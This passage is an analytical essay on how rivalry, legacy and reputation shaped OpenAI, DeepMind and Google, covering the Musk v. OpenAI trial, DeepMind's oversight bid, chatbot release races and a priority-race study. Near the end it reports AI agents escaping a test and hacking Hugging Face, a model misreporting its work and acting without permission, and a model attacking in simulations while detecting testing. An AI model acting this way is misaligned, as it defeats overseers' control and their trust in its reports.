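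The longer extracts make Brockman look more scrupulous, but they don't remove the conflict. The same entry includes the words "the true answer is that we want him out". He and Sutskever also concluded that they "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Less than three months later, he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" and called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He may have changed his mind, or been telling Musk what Musk wanted to hear.

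Brockman's diary also touches on status. After a meeting at which Musk doubted that they could raise the money, Brockman wrote that success would show they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". In the extracts OpenAI chose to print, he worries a good deal about honesty, money and control, but hardly at all about whether AGI would be safe. This may be weak evidence of his priorities, since he told the court that the diary was a stream of consciousness and not a log of his actions or feelings (Ars Technica, *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury*, 2026).

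### The verdict and the exhibits

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charity and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk had two years to bring one of his claims and three to bring the other, according to The Ringer (2026). He announced he would appeal.

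The jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduces. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or what had motivated them. The judge's remark that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury was also about the dates. In an earlier order, she had called the question of whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

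The exhibits are therefore about as useful as they were before the verdict. The emails and diary entries were written at the time, so using them doesn't require trusting a witness's memory. But no court has endorsed either Musk's or OpenAI's reading of them. Many of the emails are partly redacted, and the copies differ. OpenAI's version of the September 20 exchange gives Altman's reply the same time as Musk's first email, while the court copy dates it to the next morning.

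The trial was also a poor test of whether OpenAI had been careful. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. Whether the founders had betrayed a charity or broken promises to their donors was a separate question from whether they had built AI safely.

### What the fear did for safety

The founders' fear of Google's power led them to accept real limits on their own power. They chose a nonprofit because they did not want investors to decide how to use AGI. When they created a for-profit in 2019 to raise billions of dollars, they capped investors' returns (at 100 times the investment for the first round) and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board used that control in 2023, when it briefly dismissed Altman.

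The founders had more mixed views on openness, which they had adopted partly to attract staff and were prepared to give up for safety. In January 2016 an acquaintance warned Musk that giving away AI research could increase the danger. Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, so that nobody unscrupulous could copy it, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

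The most unusual limit was in the Charter OpenAI published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and assist it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Brockman had suggested something similar to Musk in January, writing that OpenAI should not be willing "to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

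This promise addresses the main danger of fearing a rival, because it commits OpenAI to give up first place when a close race would leave too little time for safety. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values, and no outsider can invoke the clause. In 2017 its founders thought DeepMind was the lab most likely to build AGI first, and they suspected its leader of wanting to rule the world. They would have found it hard to accept that DeepMind shared their values, even though it was the rival to which the promise was most likely to apply.

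### Whether OpenAI sped up the race

Google and Facebook were already racing to build better AI when Altman wrote to Musk, and they had reasons to do so that didn't depend on OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and DeepMind spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. Sutskever estimated that in 2017 Google Brain alone had more than 160 times as many chips as OpenAI. Facebook was also hiring AI researchers at very high salaries.

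OpenAI intensified the competition for researchers from its first day, as DeepMind tried to keep people from joining and both sides raised their offers. It may also have helped Google directly by publishing its research. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that an underfunded lab that published its work could be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. These effects were probably small, though. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to Google and DeepMind at 0% unless it changed dramatically.

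The 2019 decision to raise billions therefore mattered more for the race than the 2015 founding, because a company with Microsoft's money could put much more pressure on Google than a small nonprofit could. Fear of Google had led the founders to choose a nonprofit in 2015. Once they knew what the hardware would cost, they added a for-profit, largely because they thought they could not otherwise keep up with Google.

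The founders could have stopped trying to keep up with Google and kept OpenAI a small lab that worked on safety and advised governments, which Brockman also listed among its tasks. But staying small was not among the options in his diary in November 2017, which were a for-profit, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and leaving to do "our own thing". If the founders had only wanted to keep Google from controlling AGI, they would at least have had to ask whether another competitor would help. They apparently did not ask, which suggests that they also wanted to build AGI themselves.

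Their best defence is that Google would have reached AGI anyway, alone and unchecked. This depends on how fast Google would have moved without a serious competitor, which nobody knew in 2015. At the trial the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the economic rewards for the first company to build AGI "may lead to safety being a secondary consideration" and that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". Under cross-examination he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI. Musk had also founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

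## Scientific legacy: DeepMind's attempts to secure independent oversight

Demis Hassabis was trying to keep Google from gaining sole control of AGI while OpenAI's founders worried that he might gain it himself. He and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on conditions that limited what Google could do with their work. They then spent years asking for a legal structure to enforce those limits, which Google finally refused in 2021. Hassabis has always described his aim as scientific discovery, so his career is a good test of whether wanting to leave a legacy makes the head of an AI lab more careful.

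### What Hassabis says he wants

Hassabis wrote his first game-playing program, for Othello, in 1988, before he was a teenager, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*. When he started DeepMind in 2010, he planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, as an interviewer at Stanford's business school reminded him (Stanford GSB, 2026). In a published dialogue with Manyika, he said nothing thrilled him more than "discovering something new for the very first time".

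That remark combines curiosity with a desire to make the discovery "for the very first time," which requires getting there before anyone else. Someone who was only curious would be nearly as happy to read about it in another lab's paper.

The fullest account of Demis Hassabis's motives is Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. As a doctoral student, Hassabis read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who has to save the human race, and felt that someone had finally written a book about him. The blog tianpan.co (2026) retells the story and calls it "half charming, half alarming". The reviewer millicosm, in *Book Review*, sees three sides of Hassabis in the biography: a scientist,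 a visionary who wants to use his gifts for everyone's benefit, and a games player who above all likes to win. Geoffrey Hinton called him the most competitive person he had ever met. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis built a secret hedge fund inside DeepMind to beat Jim Simons, the mathematician famous for his trading profits.

Most of this comes from Hassabis himself, who was already famous when he talked to Mallaby and may have remembered his life as more single-minded than it was. DeepMind's choice of projects is better evidence. Its program AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, which biologists had been trying to do for fifty years. In 2022 DeepMind put its predictions for nearly every known protein in a free database. AlphaFold won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.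 The project wasn't a sacrifice, since it also brought Google prestige and led to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Hassabis runs. But a lab that cared mainly about revenue would probably have worked on something else.

Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer and DeepMind would have done more work like AlphaFold. His record before 2022 supports this claim, although it was easy to make once he no longer had the choice.

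### The ethics board

In 2014, DeepMind's founders asked Google for an independent ethics board, a ban on military and surveillance uses of their technology, and substantial autonomy. Google agreed to all three, according to 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese article that gives no source for the terms. A *Book review* of Mallaby on the forum LessWrong reports that co-founder Mustafa Suleyman pressed hardest for the board.

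The board met once, and Google never published its membership. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Elon Musk hosted the meeting at SpaceX's headquarters in the summer of 2015. By then, Musk was already discussing a rival lab with Sam Altman. The people best qualified to oversee an AI lab from outside may, like Musk, have plans of their own in the field, which gives the company a fair reason not to show them its research.

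新智元 reports that Google's AI Principles, published in 2018, later replaced the board. The principles were promises that Google alone wrote, interpreted and could change.

DeepMind may have had a stronger safeguard. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a contract from the time of the sale gave an ethics board legal control of any AGI that DeepMind created. But the board would gain control only once somebody declared that AGI had arrived, and Hassabis sets a very high standard for that. In February 2026 he proposed that a true AGI should be able to work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what scientists knew in 1901, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). By that definition, Google could build and sell every model that fell short of the standard without giving the board control.

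### The bid for independence

Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to isolate DeepMind from corporate interference. He spent several years trying to separate it from Google, or at least to have it operate independently. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) describes a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with duties to the world as well as to its owner.

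One version of the plan had $5 billion in backing, including $1 billion that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman promised. 新智元 describes a nine-member board with three seats each for DeepMind, Google's parent company Alphabet and independent members. The independent members would have had the deciding votes whenever DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed. The founders, who had almost no power as employees, would have gained some but not control, whereas someone who wanted to be the dictator Musk feared would have asked for a majority.

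Google rejected DeepMind's attempts to secure independent oversight because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses. It ended the talks in April 2021, and DeepMind's managers learned that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review their work.

Hassabis stayed at Google. Resigning would have been strong evidence that oversight mattered more to him than the work did, because he would have had to leave behind his team, its computers and AlphaFold, which had just had its greatest success. He may also have thought that he could do more good inside Google than outside it. A founder motivated by legacy has a weak bargaining position when someone else owns his life's work, because he can't credibly threaten to leave it and the owner knows this. Google could therefore refuse Hassabis in 2021 without much fear of losing him.

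### The merger and the broken conditions

In April 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). Hassabis took charge of the combined group. "This is wartime," he told Mallaby around then, and said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". He organised researchers into "strike teams", a method he knew from making video games, and had them work on shared code towards set goals. TBPN Digest credits this with helping Google's Gemini models overtake OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years.

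Hassabis may have regretted that the race had started, but once it had, he evidently wanted to win it. It doesn't sound as if his employer had forced him out of research.

DeepMind also became more secretive. In 2024 it published AlphaFold 3, which can help in designing drugs, without the code other scientists needed to check and build on it. It released the code for academic use six months later, after many scientists protested. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish and was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources described an effort to protect Google's competitive position, although secrecy can also keep methods from careless developers. Scientists earn their reputations by publishing, so Google was putting its lead ahead of its researchers' chance of a legacy.

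Google next abandoned the ban on military use. In 2024 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end military access to their technology, and 新智元 reports that three months later they had received no substantive answer. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis, who had demanded the ban eleven years earlier, was one of two executives who signed the announcement. It cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI, a version of the less-careful-rival argument. He may have changed his mind as the world became more dangerous, but Google also had military customers, and he could not overrule it. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting an "employee revolt" at DeepMind over defence work.

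### How legacy affects caution

A founder who hopes to be remembered for centuries has good reasons to be careful, since one disaster could become all people remember about him. He can also accept a year's delay that would ruin a sales forecast, because it hardly matters in the history of science. And he can pursue safe achievements. AlphaFold gave DeepMind a great discovery at little risk to anyone, because a protein structure doesn't act on its own.

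But a discovery adds to Hassabis's scientific legacy only if he makes it. A lab that loses the race to solve one problem in biology can choose another, whereas AGI will be invented only once. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book, describes Hassabis's hope of building a machine that could occupy a place in the cosmos "once ascribed to an all-powerful divinity". Anyone who sees AGI in these terms will find it hard to come second. The wish for a legacy therefore supports caution best when there are many discoveries to make, and tends to undercut it when there is only one.

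Fear of a bad reputation is also a poor guide to the worst dangers. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame its inventor. If a race among five labs led to a smaller catastrophe, historians would divide the blame among all of them, but the first to build AGI could expect most of the credit. Someone who thought only of his legacy would therefore take too many risks when the blame would be shared. Hassabis's separate concern for humanity may well correct for that.

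### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that it "would be good to have a slightly slower pace", and that this would need coordination among companies (quoted in Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*). Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other large AI company were willing to join. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and added that he had always dreamed of the labs collaborating scientifically as AGI came close.

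A pause that every lab joined would leave their positions in the race unchanged, so it would barely reduce Hassabis's chance of being first. However, someone who cared only about safety might also want every lab to join, because a lab that stopped alone might just give others the lead, so his answer fits both motives. Scientific collaboration would be a harder test, since he would have to share the credit.

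Hassabis went further in July, writing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the technical risks were manageable "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that the field was not doing so. He proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by industry. Labs would at first voluntarily submit their models to it up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and other lab leaders on the plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

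The plan relies partly on status. Hassabis expected labs to want the official "frontier" label, which he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". The prestige might persuade a proud lab to accept testing. But a lab would earn the label by building a model that scored highly enough on capability benchmarks, so the prestige would also reward it for continuing to compete on capabilities.

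In September he publicly supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to pace AI development, writing that "the direction is correct" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A month later, however, he told The Wall Street Journal that lawmakers were trying to regulate something nobody yet fully understood, and that bad rules would do more harm than no rules (程). This is consistent with his July plan if he objected only to fixed laws and still wanted tests that experts could update every few months, but it also put him against the bills then under discussion.

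### What DeepMind did meanwhile

On August 5, 2026, three weeks after publishing his plan, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff he wanted time to focus on "the big picture" and on curing diseases at Isomorphic (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). In a message published in the same document, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's new head, promised "absolute intention and velocity" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

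DeepMind was releasing models slowly, but not out of caution. It had missed three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Engineers told Fortune that the company had neglected AI coding, and some of Axios' sources blamed low morale.

Google responded by intensifying its AI work. Its co-founder Sergey Brin urged leading AI staff to devote themselves to Gemini and directed resources towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, according to 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026). In his July essay, Hassabis had warned that such systems would need "robust safeguards" to keep them under control. In November, Kavukcuoglu named recursive self-improvement as a major reason for DeepMind's progress and faster releases, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google may have been developing the safeguards at the same time,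 but a faster schedule conflicts with Hassabis's request for "time and space".

Hassabis probably had little power to prevent this even before August. 智东西 reports that Kavukcuoglu had overseen Gemini for more than a year, and a Google spokesperson confirmed that he would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. The handover also isn't clear evidence that Hassabis had stopped caring about the race. In his farewell message, he told staff that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here".

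### Motive and ownership

Google's ownership of DeepMind explains most of what happened to the lab's independent oversight. Hassabis wanted to make great discoveries as much in 2014 as in 2023, so that wish can't explain why the safeguards disappeared. AI, however, became more valuable to Google. While DeepMind's research earned little, its founders could choose which problems to work on and negotiate over who would control the results. Once Google needed AI for search and cloud computing, it used its legal right as owner to take control.

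The founders' motives still mattered because they led to the conditions on the sale. Sellers interested only in money would hardly have asked for an ethics board. The same motives also explain why DeepMind developed AlphaFold.

Ownership is a weaker explanation of why DeepMind raced. OpenAI had a nonprofit board and no parent company, and it raced too, largely because computing power cost more than donors would give. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same bills, and $5 billion would not have covered them for long. The nine-member board might have kept the ban on military use, but it would have been much less likely to slow Gemini after ChatGPT, because at least three of its members would have represented DeepMind, whose leader believed he was at war.

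## Reputation and being first: ChatGPT's release and Google's response

Google had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but kept it from most of the public. It announced a rival product less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Google's leaders were worried about the company's reputation when they made both decisions.

### Google's restraint

Google first showed its chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 and let outsiders try it only in limited demonstrations. Two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted a public release. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that they left to found their own company after Google repeatedly refused.

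In mid-December 2022, when ChatGPT was already famous, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that Google ran much more "reputational risk" by giving wrong information and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to CNBC's account in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. He conceded that ChatGPT's way of answering "really strikes a need that people seem to have" (9to5Google, 2022). He and chief executive Sundar Pichai said Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* links this to the billions of people who use Google's search engine.

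Dean and Pichai had a reason to describe Google's position as a deliberate choice rather than a failure, because they were explaining to anxious staff why a much smaller company had got ahead. But the departure of De Freitas and Shazeer about a year earlier shows that Google really had been holding back, and that it had lost good engineers as a result.

Dean worried that wrong answers would embarrass Google in front of its users. That concern, though, gave him no reason to worry about dangers that users would never notice. His argument also applied only to companies with a reputation to lose. OpenAI had about 375 employees and no search engine, so it could risk mistakes that Google could not.

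### Thirteen days

OpenAI had meant to release GPT-4 in early 2023, after months of testing. In mid-November 2022, its executives told staff to put out a free chatbot within two weeks. Some feared that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023). They also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an older model, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later.

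The Atlantic reported a year later that the rumours inside OpenAI were about Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, but was keeping it for research at the time. OpenAI therefore hurried to beat a competitor that was holding its own product back, although OpenAI's executives could not have known how long Anthropic would wait.

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a success. Greg Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article that New Savanna quotes. Employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people used it within five days. Many employees who weren't working on the launch, including some in safety roles, did not notice it, according to an account on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

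OpenAI's expectations were so low that it can't have been counting on quick sales. ChatGPT was free, and each conversation cost the company a few cents in computing, which Roose thought probably added up to millions of dollars a week. OpenAI began selling a subscription only in February 2023. The fear of being upstaged was a concern about status, though status was worth a lot to OpenAI, which soon afterwards reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft.

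Altman tried to limit the attention ChatGPT was getting. In December, when Brockman tweeted that it had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet and told him that advertising such rapid growth was unwise. Roose's sources said that Altman feared a backlash from regulators and inflated expectations of later models. He too was protecting OpenAI's reputation, but he wanted less publicity than Brockman did.

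The launch itself added only modest risk, because the model was old and OpenAI held GPT-4 back for further work. The launch had a much larger effect on OpenAI's competitors.

### Google's haste

Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 and began to fast-track its AI products. According to an internal presentation described by The New York Times in January 2023, Google would speed up approval by the staff who review products for fairness and ethics, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. This is unusually direct evidence that Google decided to be less cautious, since it had not learned in those few weeks that chatbots were safer than it had thought.

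Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." On February 8, after reporters noticed that Google's advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion.

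Google opened Bard to the public on March 21. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested it beforehand had called it "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy", and that one had warned that its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death. Another employee had written in February that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed AI products for risk, overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone, and that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers.

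The employees' complaints are good evidence that Google knew about Bard's faults, but ChatGPT made similar mistakes and was already in wide use. Google could reasonably have thought that one more unreliable chatbot would add little harm. But if every company reasons this way, each can justify releasing a product as unreliable as the worst one already on the market. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom".

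### Status and revenue

Google had an obvious commercial reason to hurry. It earns most of its money from advertising, much of it alongside search results. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quotes Brian Nowak, a Morgan Stanley analyst, who described a persistent fear that language models could take some of that market and replace Google as people's way into the internet. Nadella told the Financial Times that search profits were a bonus for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of its own.

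This threat explains why Google needed a chatbot, but not why it needed to announce one that week. TechRadar thought any disruption to Google's business was still some time off, so Google would probably have lost few customers by working on Bard for a few more months. Announcing Bard a day before Microsoft's event mainly kept Google from looking slow, though looking slow could also have cost it money because investors were watching.

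Google's reputational and financial motives are hard to separate any further, because its reputation for accurate answers is a source of revenue. Its executives could say they were serving shareholders both when they protected that reputation in 2022 and when they risked it in 2023. Waiting did almost no harm to Google's reputation before ChatGPT, because few people outside the industry knew it was withholding a chatbot. ChatGPT's release made it obvious to the public that Google hadn't released one.

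### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI responded that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

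These accounts are compatible. A team may be able to run every required test in a week, but it will have little time to repeat a strange result or find its cause. Reporting bad news will also be harder once the date is fixed and invitations have been sent.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference to draw attention away from it. OpenAI would have earned nearly as much from the model by launching two weeks later, so it seems to have chosen the date mostly for attention.

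### Priority races among biologists

Cases like these can't show how much wanting to be first reduces the quality of work, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o if Google hadn't held a conference. Hill and Stein (2025) made a better comparison in *Race to the Bottom* by studying structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins by experiment and compete to publish each structure first.

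A scientist who loses one of these races is nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and gets 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Scientists guessed that losing would mean 59% fewer citations, according to a passage that iSchools quotes, so they hurry partly because they overestimate what they would lose.

In Hill and Stein's model, the longer a scientist works on a protein structure, the better the result, but the more likely it is that someone else will publish first. Important proteins attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most hurried and least careful work on the most important proteins.

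They tested this on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, each the first of its kind. They measured a project's potential by predicting how highly cited the resulting paper would be in its first three years. The prediction used only facts a scientist could have known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. It accounts for only about 18% of the variation in citations.

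They measured a structure's quality by how well the scientist had carried out the work, whatever its importance. Their index combines three measures:

- the resolution, which is the smallest detail visible in the X-ray data
- how well the finished model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the scientist set aside as a check
- the share of the protein's building blocks that the model puts at implausible angles

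Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 60% more likely to end in a race between two teams. Scientists finished them about two and a half months faster than the less promising ones, which typically took 1.8 years, and the resulting protein structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality followed a bell curve, the average structure from a more promising project would be worse than roughly three quarters of those from less promising ones. Senior scientists also did worse work on the more promising of their own projects, so the result doesn't depend on careless scientists choosing promising projects.

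Promising proteins might just be harder to solve. Larger proteins usually are, but when Hill and Stein adjusted for size, the effect on quality shrank by only about 10%.

They ran a stronger test using scientists with less at stake in being first. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on about a fifth of their structures, while other scientists publish on more than four fifths. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, quality should fall as potential rises by the same amount in both groups.

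Quality fell much faster among the scientists competing for credit. The two groups did about equally good work on unpromising proteins. For each additional percentile of predicted citations, quality fell by 0.0082 standard deviations in the structural-genomics groups and by 0.0121 more than that among the competing scientists. The promising and unpromising projects were 32 percentiles apart, so the extra drop comes to about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate of the effect of competition, because the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about being first. Using the same method, they estimated that competition made scientists finish promising projects more than four months sooner.

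The structural-genomics groups also worked on smaller and simpler proteins, so the comparison isn't perfect. Hill and Stein therefore ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Those who read that another team was very probably working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were probably alone. The first group's estimate was about a third shorter, but its members scored only 3.4% lower on a list of checks they would make before publishing. Some respondents may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks. Surveys in other sciences gave broadly similar results.

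Scientific credit leads to grants and promotion, so status alone does not explain these results. But scientists in both groups earned a living from their research, and they differed in how much they gained by being first. This suggests that a lab could make its researchers more careful without cutting their pay if it stopped tying rewards to launch dates.

The biologists Hill and Stein studied could not see how far their competitors had got, much like OpenAI's executives in November 2022. They were reacting to what they imagined a rival had done, unlike participants in experiments who know they have fallen behind. Haste has different consequences in AI, though. Other biologists later recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. An AI company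 can also improve a hurried model, but millions of people may have used it by then. There is also no agreed index of model safety that would show outsiders how much quality the company had given up.

### OpenAI's releases in 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was publicly delaying its most capable models. In August it said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It had reason to worry because its own agents had recently escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Seetharaman reported.

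OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, first to a limited set of organisations and later to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. In 2022, some safety employees did not notice when ChatGPT launched.

On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reprinted the Reuters report. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission,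 sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

The cancellation came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, when a new model would have brought the company the most attention. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected critics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had recently reacted badly to talk of dangerous models.

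OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers don't want to pay for an agent that misreports its work, and another incident so soon after the Hugging Face one would have been very damaging. OpenAI's standard was also partly relative, since Jain compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, and OpenAI left it on sale.

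### Whether a reputation for safety pays

Customers' threats to leave OpenAI don't show whether caution is good for business. The customers may only have wanted the best available model, in which case they were punishing OpenAI for being careful. But some may have trusted Anthropic more because it presents itself as the safety-minded company.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jackson reported that it planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It therefore gave up one release and a well-timed announcement, but kept the underlying work. This was a much smaller sacrifice than accepting second place for a year. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI were behind, and had more to gain from catching up than from a reputation for care. Jackson thought they had huge incentives to release their latest models despite safety concerns.

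AI companies are also more likely to profit from avoiding some dangers than others. A business that lets an AI agent work unsupervised will soon find out if the agent lies about finished tasks, and may pay more for an honest one. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and it usually can't tell how carefully a lab has tested for that risk. Two months after GPT-4o's launch, the public learned that this testing had been done in a single week, and only because people who knew about it had talked to a newspaper.

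## Loyalty: the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders had left a nonprofit board in control of the company so that investors would not make the final decisions about AGI. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the board took him back.

### The five days

Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The others worked outside the company: Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Adam D'Angelo, founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula One race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he had been dismissed. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, reports that Altman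 asked how he could help.

The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also took Greg Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. By the next morning he was at Altman's house planning a backup company called "Phoenix", according to a summary of his interview with Farnam Street. Murati tried to bring Altman back, so on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, hired Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to the rest of the staff.

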